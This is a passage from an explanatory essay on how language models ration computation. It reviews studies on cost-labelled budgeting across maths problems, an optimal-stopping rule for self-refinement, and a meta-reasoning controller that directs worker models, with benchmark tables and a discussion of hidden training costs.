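Both of these methods shorten one answer at a time. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to divide one budget among three mathematics problems, the kind of task on which untrained models do badly. The model sees all three problems but has to take them in order. Before each one, it writes a label that either predicts the length of the solution (under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512) or marks the problem as not worth attempting.

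The model first learns the labels from its own past attempts, and problems it failed every time get the label for skipping. It then trains on whole exams with a limit of 1,024 tokens. It gets a point only if both the answer and the predicted length are right. Skipping a problem scores nothing but leaves more tokens for the others.

The table shows the average score out of three, including a version trained in the same two stages but without the labels.

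| Training | Mixed order, 1,024 tokens | Mixed order, 512 tokens | Hard problems first, 1,024 tokens | Hard problems first, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Without cost labels | 1.21 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| With cost labels | 1.13 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 0.93 |

The labels made scores slightly worse at the budget used in training, but improved them when the budget was halved, which the model had not been trained on. The labels matched the actual length about nine times out of ten, far more often than the forecasts of untrained models did, though these problems are short and the length categories are wide.

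Much of the trained model's improvement over the untrained one does not come from rationing tokens better. With 4,096 tokens for three problems, the limit hardly matters, yet the trained model scored 1.14 and the untrained one 0.68. That gap of 0.46 is most of the 0.53 gain in the first column. The gain in the last column is 0.78, so better rationing probably accounts for a good part of it.

The budget covers everything the model writes, including the labels, so this experiment counts the computation used for prediction. It doesn't count the computation used for training, in which the model wrote 12 complete attempts at every practice exam.

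Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the second stage of training with an outside allocator, a simple program that read the cost labels and kept the answers with the lowest values that fitted the budget. It changed the scores by at most 0.02 and did no better than the model without it, even though the comparison favoured it. The model first answered all three problems without a limit, the allocator then discarded some of the answers, and the computation used to produce those answers was not counted.

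### A controller with one number

A more successful controller decides when a model should stop correcting its own work. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, studied models that write a program, receive a score between 0 and 1 for its correctness and efficiency, and try again. The loop keeps the best program so far, so the score never falls. If a perfect program is worth β dollars and another attempt costs *c*, the model should continue as long as

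β × (expected improvement in the score) > *c*.

In their data, the higher the score already was, the less another attempt improved it. They proved that when this is true, the best policy is to stop once the score reaches a threshold that stays the same from one attempt to the next. The bicycle seller's target price worked the same way. The controller only has to compare the score with the threshold after each attempt, so its overhead is close to zero.

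The three models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, which cost 1, 0.25 and 0.5 cents per attempt, respectively. Hammar and colleagues ran each model on 50 tasks to learn how fast it improves, then tested the rule on 50 others. For every model and all four values of β, the rule had a higher average value after costs than stopping after any fixed number of attempts from one to six.

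The score subtracts the price of every further attempt, including attempts that made the program worse. It leaves out the computer time for running the tests that produce the score, and the cost of collecting the original data. That data came from ten rounds of correction on 50 tasks, which cost about $5 for the Claude model, so the rule has to save 500 attempts to recover the expense. Finding the threshold took seconds on a desktop chip.

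This works because an outside test scores each attempt. Someone who asks a model for a business plan has no such test, so a controller would have to judge the unfinished work to produce a score.

### A controller that directs other models

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built a controller of that kind at Meta, called the Meta-Reasoning Agent. It uses a language model to direct workers, which are calls to the same model or coding agents that run on it. Suppose the task is to prove a theorem, and a worker has returned a proof with one doubtful step. The controller goes through four stages:

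1. It assesses the new work and records that the step is unverified.
2. It proposes what to do next, such as checking the step, repairing it or starting again. At this stage it doesn't see the remaining budget, so that it won't rule out expensive ideas too early.
3. It evaluates the proposals against the remaining budget and chooses one.
4. It dispatches the work, with instructions and whichever earlier results the worker needs, or it stops and submits an answer.

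The third stage is a judgement in words. Nothing in the system calculates the value of a computation.

The baseline was a simpler agent that had the same workers but chose each action in a single call, after rereading the whole history. Both agents were tested on 30 olympiad-style proofs (IMO ProofBench-Advanced), 120 puzzles on coloured grids (ARC-AGI-2), 507 problems with many dependent steps (LongCoT-mini) and 200 tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it could run but not read (ProgramBench). Each agent could make up to 100 model calls per problem, or 1,200 on ProgramBench. The table gives the simpler agent's score first.

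| Model | Proofs | Grid puzzles | Long problems | Rebuilding programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The limit includes the controller's calls and those that workers make in failed attempts, which is stricter accounting than in most such work. But calls can be short or very long, and the experiment did not match tokens, running time or electricity. The simple agent reread histories of up to a million characters, while the controller worked from a much shorter summary, so it is unclear which agent used more computation per call.

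Both agents were allowed 1,200 calls per task, but with GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench the simple agent stopped after about 216 on average, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all of them. The Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 7.8 points higher but made at least 850 more calls per task, or over 100 for each point gained. The test gave no credit for unused calls, so using them was the right choice. A customer who pays for each call might prefer the agent that stopped early.

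With a small budget, the controller can use up calls that the workers need. When each task allowed only 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6 with the controller and 62.7 without it. At 1,200 calls, it scored 1.9 points higher with the controller. On the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, the controller did worse than the simple agent, apparently because repeated checking sometimes led it to abandon a correct answer.

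Where the controller helped, it did so partly by judging work better. Gemini's workers rated their correct proof above their incorrect one in 55% of pairs, hardly better than chance, while the controller did so in 88%. Dahal and colleagues changed the staging, the summary and the memory at once, so the results don't show which of them matters.

### When the price of computation changes

De Sabbata and colleagues fixed the price of computation, γ, before training, so a model trained that way will keep economising on tokens even after they become much cheaper. At the rate Roodman measured, the cost of a given level of performance halves in just over three months. Hammar's threshold is easier to update because the operator can enter the new price and recompute the threshold in seconds.

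Training can also teach a network to respond to the penalty for extra computation, if its input includes that penalty. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a learner predicted labels with simple rules and could accept a stated penalty to use a richer set of rules for the remaining rounds. Accepting it is worthwhile, roughly, when the gain per round times the number of rounds left exceeds the penalty. Small networks learned to follow this condition closely from their net scores alone. Ready-made language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not, even when told the gain. Three models did weigh the gain correctly against the penalty and the rounds left when they could reason at length first, but their scores included no penalty for that reasoning.

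### The regress after training or control

These results are evidence against the idea that deciding how to compute must use up whatever computation it saves. Hammar's rule improved the net result with almost no overhead, and the Meta-Reasoning Agent did better than its rival even though its own calls counted against the same allowance. Neither method needed an endless series of further decisions about how to decide.

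Somebody still had to decide that one level of control was enough. The Meta-Reasoning Agent has to start using calls before it can assess anything, so it cannot determine in advance whether a particular task is long enough to justify running it. Its operator can consult the benchmark scores, but producing them took hundreds of thousands of calls that are not included in any score.

Training shifts the decision about how much to compute to the developers, who must choose how many rounds to run and which values of γ to try. Each trial requires another training run. No experiment here could show that a method is the best once all computation is counted, because each compares only a few alternatives and leaves out the computation used to find them. De Sabbata and colleagues believe that a wider search for settings would have improved their method further, but they left it for later because they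 lacked the computing power.
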